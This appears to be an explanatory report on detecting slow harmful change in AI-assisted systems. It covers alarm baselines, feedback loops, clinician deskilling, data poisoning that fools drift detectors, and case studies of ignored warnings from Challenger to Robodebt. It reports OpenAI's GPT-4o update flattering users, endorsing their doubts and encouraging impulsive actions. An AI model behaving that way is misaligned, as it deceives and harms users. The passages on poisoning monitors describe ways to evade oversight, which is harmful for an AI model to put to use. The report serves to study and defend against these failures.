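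If the alarm compares spending with the previous month, the difference is always 1 per cent and the alarm never fires, even though spending is 43 per cent higher after 36 months (1.01 to the power of 36 is 1.43). If it compares spending with the starting level, the alarm fires in month five, when the difference rises from 4.1 to 5.1 per cent.

Staff can undo this advantage by moving the baseline themselves. Suppose they dismiss the alarm in month five as normal growth and make that month's spending the new baseline. The next alarm then comes in month ten. If they do the same each time, they will see seven alarms in three years, each for a rise of about 5 per cent, and spending will still end up 43 per cent higher.

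### How much can change without an alarm

For simplicity, suppose the threshold is fixed at $5,000 a month above the baseline. With a fixed baseline, monthly spending can never be more than $5,000 above its starting level without triggering an alarm. But an extra $5,000 a month adds up to $180,000 over 36 months, and the total keeps growing for as long as the clinic stays open.

If the baseline is always the previous month, spending can rise by $5,000 each month without triggering an alarm. After 36 months, it could be $180,000 a month above its starting level, and the total extra spending could reach $3.33 million. An updated baseline therefore limits neither how far a quantity can move undetected nor the harm that accumulates over time, whereas a fixed baseline limits the movement but not the accumulated harm.

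A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart with a fixed baseline reduces the accumulated harm. Extra spending over T months can total at most h + kT without triggering an alarm, where h is the chart's threshold and k is its monthly allowance. The table shows the limits for a threshold d of $5,000, with k at $1,000 and h at $5,000.

| Method | Most that monthly spending can rise by month T | Most that the extra spending can total by month T | Total after 36 months |
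|---|---|---|---|
| Previous month as baseline | d × T | d × T × (T + 1) ÷ 2 | $3,330,000 |
| Fixed baseline | d | d × T | $180,000 |
| Fixed baseline with CUSUM | h + k | h + k × T | $41,000 |

The CUSUM total still has no upper limit, because an extra $1,000 a month can continue forever. A smaller allowance would reduce the total but cause more false alarms.

### The cost of a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline also flags changes that nobody needs to prevent. If implant prices rise by 3 per cent a year, spending will be 5 per cent above the baseline after about 20 months, even if physicians choose implants exactly as before. From then on the alarm will fire every month. Likewise, the Australian hospital in the admission-prediction study would have seen a red flag for patients' main complaints in nearly every quarter.

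The clinic could correct for known causes by tracking spending per patient at the first year's prices. But a correction can hide harm. If the tool marks 43 per cent more patients as candidates for an implant, total spending rises by 43 per cent but spending per candidate stays the same. The clinic should keep the original figures beside the corrected ones, and record who changed a baseline and why.

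Some software moves its baseline automatically. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes detectors that issue a warning and start to store recent cases. If the change continues, they issue a second signal, and the system replaces its model with one trained on the stored cases. This keeps the model accurate when the world has really changed, but it also makes the recent data the new baseline, whether or not anyone has asked why they changed.

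### When advice changes the data

A system can cause slow harm by learning from the results of its own advice. Suppose 40 of the patients referred to the clinic have had two emergency admissions and another 40 have had one. Without a place at the clinic, 40 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second would have another emergency admission within a year. A place halves a patient's risk. The tool correctly gives all 40 places to the first group, so eight patients in that group and ten in the second have another emergency admission, 18 in total.

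The vendor then retrains the tool on these results but leaves out which patients had a place. In the new data, the risk is 20 per cent for patients with two admissions and 25 per cent for patients with one. The tool now gives the places to the wrong group, and the next 80 patients have 21 emergency admissions instead of 18. The retrained tool fits its data perfectly. An input monitor would not detect the mistake either, because the mix of patients has not changed. The hospital would discover it a year later, when 40 per cent of the patients with two admissions returned as emergencies instead of the predicted 20 per cent. The hospital could avoid the mistake by recording who received a place and estimating each patient's risk without a place.

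Advice can also change the people who receive it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to an AI and back to people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their judgements labelled 65 per cent of the groups as more sad.

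New participants, who had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time on their own, then used this classifier. In each trial they judged a group of faces, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Among their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase.

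The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. If the labels give no reliable information about the faces and 53 per cent of them are "more sad", a classifier will be right most often by always answering "more sad". Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on random labels with this slight imbalance, and it always answered "more sad". When they trained one on accurate labels with the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Past decisions by physicians are also inconsistent, so a hospital tool trained on them might exaggerate a small bias in the same way.

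The AI influenced people partly because it was consistent and partly because they knew it was an AI. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when another person disagreed. In a separate task, participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased by a similar amount, but participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also misjudged how far a system had influenced them.

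The tasks were simple, and in the main experiment Glickman and Sharot followed the bias through only one round. They did not retrain the classifier on the judgements it had influenced, so the experiment does not show how much the bias would grow if the cycle continued.

Monitoring only the AI would not have revealed the change, because the classifier stayed the same while people used it. The people and the AI probably agreed more often as the experiment went on, which a hospital might take as a sign of success. Comparing each block with the previous one would probably have missed the change too, since the rise averaged about two percentage points per block. Detecting it required either the participants' answers from before they used the AI or the true expressions of the faces.

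### Endoscopists after a period of AI use

Doctors who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined this at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks inside the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off others, so the same 19 endoscopists worked both with and without it.

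| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Whether the AI appears to help depends on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unassisted colonoscopies in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before the software arrived. Chance could explain either of these smaller differences, but the example shows how a hospital could believe a tool was helping while its patients were no better off than before.

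Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of such software if their unassisted endoscopists had already become used to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking whether each trial's unassisted endoscopists had used AI.

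The study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, which could partly be a return to their usual level after an unusually good period. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so it is unclear how much the fall would matter to patients.

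A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it. Among the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not clearly higher than before AI once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

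Both results can be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and may have paid less attention on the days without it. The Norwegian study measured performance after AI had been removed completely, when people had time to regain their old habits. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for experienced endoscopists is compatible with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists.

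*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classifies the evidence for skill loss as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or from designs open to other explanations. That is a fair judgement. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American there is no established solution to deskilling.

Monitoring the software would not have detected the endoscopists' decline, because the software could go on marking the same growths in the same kinds of images while they became worse at finding growths without it. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. A hospital that uses AI for every colonoscopy cannot do this, because it has no unassisted results.

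Even with such results, a gradual loss would be hard to see in one person. By a standard formula, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The average endoscopist in the Polish study performed only 76 across the two periods combined, so a department would have to combine its endoscopists' results or wait years.

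### False data that looks like a real change

Some slow changes are deliberate. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish valid drift, which comes from a real change in the data source, from adversarial drift, in which someone adds false data to imitate a change. False data can make a system adapt to a change that never happened or delay its response to a real one. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors cannot tell adversarial drift from valid drift because their designers assumed all drift was real.

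At the clinic, for example, 100 patients who have kidney disease might have a 40 per cent risk of an emergency admission. If a referring practice adds the same diagnosis code to 50 patients whose risk is 20 per cent, the average risk among coded patients falls to 33 per cent. A retrained tool would then give fewer points for kidney disease, and patients who really have it could lose their places. An input monitor would show only that the diagnosis had become more common, which more testing could also explain.

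Korycki and Krawczyk's defence is a detector that learns a compressed description of recent data. It tries to reconstruct each new case from this description, and a rise in its errors indicates drift. They changed how the detector learns so that corrupted cases influence it less, and report that it performed well under simulated attacks. Such a method works only if false cases look different from genuine ones or are too few to shape the description. Invented diagnoses in otherwise ordinary records might meet neither condition.

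In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (October 2026) tested whether ordinary drift alarms respond to false data. They used five classifiers that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. In some runs they mislabeled a share of the training samples, and in others they added noise to the measurements. They checked whether the alarms coincided with altered samples. In one run with noise, one of 24 alarms did, and in the runs with wrong labels, none did.

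This count is weaker evidence than it seems. In some runs the researchers changed every label in the training data, so every alarm should have coincided with an altered sample if both came from the same data. They still found no overlap, which suggests that the alarms came from a different part of the data. Comparing the number of alarms with and without false labels is more informative:

| Classifier | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 40% of labels changed | Alarms with correct labels | Alarms with 40% of labels changed |
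|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 13 | 13 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 13 | 13 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 13 | 3 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 2 | 5 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 0 | 15 |

The alarms were somewhat informative, because they became more frequent for the two classifiers that false labels damaged most. But the Adaptive Random Forest's alarms became rarer as its accuracy fell. Three classifiers, including this one, raised 13 alarms even without false labels, so someone who saw 13 alarms could not tell whether the data were false. The 94.2 per cent figure also means little, because a classifier could apparently reach it by giving every sample the most common label.

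Nwokoye and colleagues used one dataset and did not test for statistical significance. They also altered a constant share of the samples instead of increasing the share slowly, so a patient attacker might be harder to detect than their results suggest. Drift detectors can also be attacked. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that detectors can respond to attacks differently from the classifiers they accompany.

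### Defences and what they assume about the adversary

A hospital can compare current figures with several baselines at once. Suppose an adversary raises implant spending by 0.4 per cent a month. After three years spending would be 15 per cent higher, but it would never be more than 4.9 per cent above its level a year earlier, so a monitor that uses that level as its baseline and has a 5 per cent threshold would not raise an alarm. Against a baseline fixed at the starting level, the rise would cross the same threshold in month 13. Rolling baselines are still useful because they can reveal a sudden jump after a harmless change has already set off the alarm on the fixed one.

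A fixed baseline limits the adversary even if he knows the threshold, though he can then go right up to it. This works only if he can't edit the baseline and hadn't started the manipulation before the hospital recorded it. If the referring practice was already inventing diagnoses in the tool's first year, the baseline contains them.

The hospital can also compare the incoming data with reference data from a separate source, such as its own repeat blood tests for a sample of patients with a kidney disease code. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, comparing the AI's judgements with the true expressions of the faces would have exposed its bias in the same way. This defence works only if the adversary controls just one of the two sources, so it fails if the practice can choose which patients are retested or if the sponsor also pays the laboratory.

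Random audits have the advantage that acting slowly does not defeat them. If the hospital checks 5 per cent of all records at random and recognises every false one it checks, the chance of catching at least one of n false records is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The auditors have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of 45 false records, whether the practice enters them all in one month or one a month for almost four years. If the auditors recognise only half of the false records they check, the chance falls to 68 per cent. The practice must also be unable to predict which records they will choose. Audits of single cases would miss a sponsor who only moves patients from one acceptable treatment to another, because each decision is defensible.

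The clinic can use the same method to look for unintended changes in its physicians' judgement. Each month it could choose 20 referrals at random and ask the physicians to rank them before they see the tool's list. Over the years, the rankings would show whether their judgement was getting worse or moving towards the tool's.

Finally, the hospital might forbid updates from moving a patient's score, however many updates it takes, more than ten points from the version that outside reviewers last approved. This assumes that the adversary cannot influence the reviewers, who could otherwise approve one ten-point change after another. It also assumes that he cannot do much harm within the limit, which is doubtful for patients near the cut-off, where two points can decide who gets a place. The limit would also delay good corrections. If the vendor found that each admission should add 6 points instead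 of 12, the score of a patient with two admissions would fall by 12 points, so the clinic would have to keep using the wrong weight until the reviewers approved the new one.

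## Cases in which a warning existed and was not acted on

Detecting a problem prevents harm only if someone responds. In four cases between 1986 and 2025, people noticed a problem before it caused harm, and official inquiries or the organisation's own account record what happened to their warnings. The systems range from a rocket booster to a chatbot, and in each case people relied on an assumption that someone had reason to doubt.

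### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery, which tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

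The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on. It could not convert this count exactly into the form it needed for its calculations, so its time fell slightly behind the true time, by 0.0034 seconds in the first hour. The radar used the calculated time to predict where a missile would appear next, and ignored everything outside a small area around that point, called the range gate. The error moved this area away from the missile:

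shift of the range gate = clock error × speed of the missile

The figures below imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. The percentages are scaled in proportion to time from an Israeli measurement of a 20 per cent shift after eight hours.

| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
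| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% (tracking fails) |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February. Its officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a software change was on its way. They did not specify how long that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

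The officials could have calculated from their data that if eight hours produced a shift of 20 per cent, 20 hours would produce the 50 per cent shift at which tracking failed. They did not, because they assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long. The Patriot's designers had meant it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, but the batteries in Saudi Arabia were defending fixed sites.

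The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew had last restarted it no later than 21 February. It must have passed the 20-hour limit by 22 February, three days before the attack. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken the crew less than five minutes a day.

GAO did not report whether the crew read the message, so giving a specific number of hours might not have saved anyone. Tracking the Scud would not have guaranteed destroying it. But although the warning was true and went out in time, even a crew that read it carefully could not have told whether 30 hours counted as "very long". Stating the officials' assumption might have helped as much as a number. If they had written "we assume that you restart at least every eight hours", any crew that did not would have known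 that the warning applied to it.

### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that hot gas had destroyed the rubber sealing rings, called O-rings, in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center.

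Some engineers had objected to the joint long before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened under load, although Thiokol had expected it to close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos of protest, in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either.

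On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged a booster O-ring. NASA and Thiokol had not expected gas to touch the rings, but as damage recurred, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In July 1985 NASA imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop further flights until everyone agreed that the problem was under control. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row. In December, Thiokol asked to close the problem in NASA's tracking system, though it was still looking for a solution. One of its engineers, Brian Russell, later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's final launch. Mulloy called this entry an error, but because of it, the last reviews did not treat the constraint as open.

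On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joint too slowly. In a teleconference with Marshall that evening, they presented the history of O-ring damage and recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, replied that the leak on the 53-degree flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when others asked him to.

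The managers compared temperatures only for the flights on which heat or gas had damaged O-rings. These seven flights, at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, showed no clear pattern. The Commission later added the 17 flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

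The undamaged flights had all been warm. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been:

(7 ÷ 24) × (6 ÷ 23) × (5 ÷ 22) × (4 ÷ 21) = 0.0033

That is about 1 in 300. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because the Commission chose the temperature that divides cold flights from warm ones after seeing the data. The table also cannot show what would happen at 26°F, because NASA had never flown at that temperature, and every damaged booster had still worked. But the table would have answered the objection about the flight at 75°F, because damage on a few warm flights is compatible with much more frequent damage on cold ones.

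Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching that same evening. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch.

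Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had been trying to prove that it was not ready. This reversal can change the decision even if nobody changes their mind about the facts. An engineer who thinks a seal has a one-in-ten chance of failing can prove neither that the launch is safe nor that it will fail, so the launch waits under the usual rule and goes ahead under the reversed one.

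The officials with final authority over the Challenger launch never heard Thiokol's objections. The launch director, the head of the shuttle programme and NASA's associate administrator for space flight all told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had not known of them. The launch director added that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. Mulloy defended not telling them by saying that his level had resolved the matter and routinely handled many problems without passing them up. The warning had also failed within Thiokol, where managers received it and then withdrew it.

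### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme later known as Robodebt. A computer took each person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their report was correct or repay part of the benefit. This automated process went further than decision support, but the ministers who approved it relied on officials' advice.

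The scheme's premise was that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, then receives a benefit for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income for them. Her annual income is $26,000, so the computer assigns her $1,000 for every fortnight, which makes it appear that she hid $13,000 of income while on the benefit. To avoid a debt, she has to find evidence of what she earned, possibly from years before. Checking payslips for a small sample of recipients would have shown that the premise was often false.

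Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reported that $1.73 billion in unlawful debts was raised against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gave a figure of more than 500,000 victims.

In November 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers told the Department of Social Services (DSS) that averaging, the scheme's premise, "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. DSS had asked for advice on the proposal, which the Department of Human Services (DHS) was developing. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found no evidence that DSS passed the advice on to DHS at the time. SBS reported that DHS consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was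 lawful.

In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The Royal Commission found that a DHS general manager who had helped write the proposal knew about both. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal.

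By the end of 2016 many people were publicly criticising the scheme as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. DHS paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, opened an inquiry. He eventually received the 2014 legal advice. But according to the Royal Commission, it came with a false explanation that the lawyers had been considering a different proposal, and without the instructions that would have shown this explanation was false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a DSS official had intentionally misled him, and classed this too as serious corrupt conduct. In April 2017 the Ombudsman found that the scheme was consistent with the law, and it resumed. It continued until September 2019, almost five years after the first advice, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging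 did not comply with the law.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that income averaging often produced wrong results, and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Several of its 57 recommendations concern disclosure. It recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they require new legislation, and that the departments document the assumptions behind such measures and give them to the Department of Finance for testing.

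Robodebt did not meet the first condition, that the disclosure be true. Cabinet could not question a premise that the proposal left out. The Ombudsman's experience is more worrying for advocates of transparency, because he obtained the crucial document, which was genuine, and still reached the wrong conclusion after being misled about what it referred to.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to the company's report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

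Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard automated evaluations, which looked good, and gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But some expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not name the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured it. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

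The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

The numbers from the trial with users were weaker evidence than they seemed. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial then measured whether people liked the result. A model would do well on this trial whether it had learned to flatter or had become more useful, so the result should not have reassured anyone who suspected flattery. Sabour and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiment, where most participants rated advisers with a hidden aim as helpful.

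The decision-makers knew about the testers' warning, which was true, but nobody understood what it meant. Like Boisjoly, the testers could not support their concern with the kind of evidence the decision-makers preferred. This account comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has investigated the decision, so it may leave out other reasons for the release, such as commercial pressure.

### An officer who was right to disbelieve an alarm

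Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who had to assess the alarm, told his superiors it was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov had to decide quickly and without proof. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also did not fully trust the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had never been certain the alarm was false. He thought his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders.

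An example with invented numbers shows why disbelief was reasonable. Suppose the United States would attack on one night in 100,000, and the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights there would be one real attack and about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. If just one real attack in ten would begin with as few missiles as the system reported, while false alarms usually showed that few, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about one in 1,000. Petrov did not calculate this way, and later put the odds at roughly even.

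Much of Petrov's story rests on his own recollections, and nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have retaliated if he had reported an attack. But it does show how knowing a system's limits can help a person judge its warnings. Petrov knew what a real attack should look like and which other instruments should detect it, so he could check the alarm independently of the system that raised it. The Patriot crew had no comparable knowledge of their own system's weakness.

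Petrov and the managers at Marshall both discounted a warning because it did not fit their experience. He was right and they were wrong, but they learned this only afterwards. A better distinction is that his disbelief delayed an irreversible step, while theirs allowed one. This distinction also has a limit, because if the attack had been real, the delay would have used up minutes that his country needed to respond.

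### Four explanations

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the United States was surprised by Japan's 1941 attack even though it had broken some Japanese codes. She argued that the relevant signals were lost among a mass of irrelevant and contradictory information, which she called noise. Each signal could also be explained by something other than an attack on Hawaii.

Noise explains part of what happened with GPT-4o. Testers can always find something odd about a new model, and a company that halted a release whenever they did would never release anything. Noise also explains part of the Challenger decision, because the leak on the warm flight seemed to contradict the engineers' theory and Mulloy had many other problems to deal with. But the managers were responsible for some of this noise, since the contradiction largely disappears once the undamaged flights are included.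 Noise does not explain Robodebt, where the lawyers' advice addressed the premise on which the scheme depended. Nor does it explain the Patriot message, since the project office had identified the problem and corrected the software within five days.

Diane Vaughan proposed a second explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal something they once regarded as a sign of danger. On her account, the managers were mostly following their organisation's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each flight that returned with a damaged O-ring made the next damaged O-ring seem acceptable, as if an alarm's baseline were moved after every flight.

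The Commission's evidence supports her account of the years before the launch. According to Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, the booster project accepted O-ring erosion and did not classify it as an anomaly, so the project did not enter cases in the log that would have brought them to his office, one level above.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they must have seemed. If each of the six flights that Mulloy allowed by waiver had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, the chance that all six would return safely would have been 53 per cent (0.9⁶). Someone who had watched six safe returns could easily have concluded that the risk was negligible.

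Vaughan's explanation fits the other cases less well. The Patriot officials believed that nobody ran the system for long, so they did not grow used to long running times. OpenAI's account describes a single release, not a series of increasingly flattering versions that testers had learned to tolerate.

People may also have had incentives to stay silent or to give the answer others wanted. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Jerald Mason, the vice president who spoke of hats, denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. The Commission's explanation is compatible with Vaughan's, although the two seem opposed. Gradual acceptance explains why managers on both sides entered the teleconference believing that the joint was safe enough. Customer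 pressure better explains why Thiokol, after advising against the launch, reversed itself within hours, when it had learned almost nothing new about the joint.

Incentives also mattered in Robodebt. In the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarked on how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings. Incentives do not explain the Patriot case, where no one gained by withholding the number. In all four cases, the people who first saw the problem spoke up. Boisjoly argued until he gave up, the lawyers wrote their advice, and the testers reported their unease. Where silence did harm, it was usually because somebody in the middle had heard the warning and did not pass it on.

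The last explanation is concealment, in which someone hides a warning or lies about it. Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep Robodebt's lack of a legal basis from becoming known. But concealment explains only part of what happened. DSS held on to its legal advice in 2014 and DHS failed to ask the right question in 2015, and neither omission required anyone to lie. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found corrupt conduct by two of them and none by the other four. It also concluded that it lacked enough admissible evidence to refer either of the two to prosecutors.

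In the Challenger case, the Commission criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. This kept information from senior officials, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Mulloy told the Commission that the issue had been in the flight readiness records all along, but the Commission found that the records for this flight did not mention it. He may have believed that earlier reports were enough.

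No single explanation covers all four cases, and none fits the Patriot case well. The Patriot officials noticed the signal, took it seriously, had no reason to hide it and told the users. They failed because they relied on an untested assumption about how those users worked. How to prevent such failures depends on which explanation applies. A clearer chart helps a manager confused by noise, but a manager who is hiding something will not publish it. A pre-agreed trigger, such as a fixed temperature limit, helps against last-minute pressure, but gradual acceptance can weaken the trigger too, as the six waivers show.

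### Warnings that look clear only afterwards

Readers today know what followed these warnings. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely and were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them. Wohlstetter made the same point about Pearl Harbor, where the signals became clear once people knew from the attack which ones mattered.

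Hindsight can bias inquiries. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reports the Challenger commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Documents can help establish what the managers knew, but hindsight can distort a judgement about what they should have known. It can also distort testimony, such as that of officials who said they would have stopped the launch if somebody had told them. They may well have believed this, but no one can test it, and few people would have told the inquiry anything else.

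One precaution is to rely on what people wrote before the outcome, such as Ray's memos, the legal advice of November 2014 and the Patriot message. OpenAI's testers also raised their concern before the release, though the public knows of it only from the company's later account. These records show that the warnings existed, but not how many other warnings the same people received about things that never went wrong.

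This leads to a second objection, that cases chosen because they ended in disaster leave out all the warnings that people rightly ignored. Suppose that a hospital group makes 1,000 changes to its software over several years, with these invented results:

| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had warned against the change | 9 | 190 | 199 |
| Nobody had warned against it | 1 | 800 | 801 |

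Harm followed only 9 of the 199 warnings, or 4.5 per cent, so a manager who dismissed every warning would have been right more than 95 per cent of the time. If she had blocked every change that drew a warning, 190 of them would have been harmless, and her staff might have stopped taking warnings seriously. The managers would still look reckless to an inquiry into the ten harmful changes, because it would find that someone had warned against nine of them.

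A change that someone had warned against was still about 36 times as likely to do serious harm as one that nobody had warned against, so it does not follow that she should have ignored the warnings. If a delay would always have prevented the harm, delaying after every warning was worthwhile as long as each delay was less than about 1/22 as bad as a serious harm (9 ÷ 199).

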